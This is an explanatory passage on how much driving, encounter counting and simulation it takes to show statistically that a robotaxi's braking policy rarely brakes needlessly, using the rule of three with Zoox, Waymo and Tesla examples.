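If events occur at a true rate of *r* per mile, the probability that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the rate is therefore below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. To show that needless hard braking happens less than once per 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without a case. If one case occurs, the required distance rises to about 47 million miles, and if two occur, to about 63 million.

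If each of the 105 Zoox robotaxis drove 100 miles a day (an assumed figure), the fleet would take almost eight years to drive 30 million miles. Waymo's fleet could cover that distance in about two months at the pace Understanding AI estimated for late 2025 and early 2026. Both companies may change their software before reaching 30 million miles, and strictly speaking, the count should restart after any change that could affect braking.

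Counting encounters can be more useful than counting miles. If vehicles meet a situation once every 10,000 miles, 30 million miles contain 3,000 encounters, and no failures in 3,000 puts the failure rate below one in 1,000. If the updated Zoox vehicles have met heavy smoke only 20 times, with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

The rule also assumes that the fleet records every event. NHTSA notes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes and could have led to under-reporting. If a fleet's logs capture only half of all events, the fleet needs 60 million miles without a recorded event instead of 30 million.

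A developer can test the new policy before it controls a vehicle by running it in the background while the old policy drives, and recording where it would have braked differently. This reveals, on real sensor data, where the new policy would react late or brake for objects that aren't there, but it can't show what would have happened after the two policies diverge. The developer can then release the update to a small part of the fleet. Because crashes are too rare to give an early warning, the developer can compare hard braking and the gaps to following vehicles between the updated vehicles and those still running the old version on the same roads.

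### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply many encounters that would be slow or dangerous to collect on the road. Suppose fleet records show that a vehicle meets a bridge shadow in low sun once every 1,000 miles. To keep needless braking at these shadows below one case per 10 million miles, the policy must brake needlessly at fewer than one in 10,000 of them. By the rule of three, showing this requires 30,000 encounters without a failure. Collecting them on the road would take 30 million miles of driving, which a simulator avoids.

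Those encounters have to differ from one another, because running one shadow 30,000 times tests the policy only on that shadow. The simulator also has to reproduce the failure. If it misses a random 20% of real failures, the developer can compensate by running 37,500 encounters instead of 30,000. But more runs won't help if it misses that 20% because it can't render glare.

When a correction is tested in simulation, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. If the new policy hits a simulated lorry that the old one avoided, and the images pass the checks against real recordings, the developer has good reason to hold back the update. A pass doesn't show how the policy will behave in situations missing from the simulator, and the developer needs fleet data to know how often each situation occurs. For example, Zoox's vehicle entered a fire scene that had no cones around it, and a test library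 in which every fire scene had cones would not have included that case.
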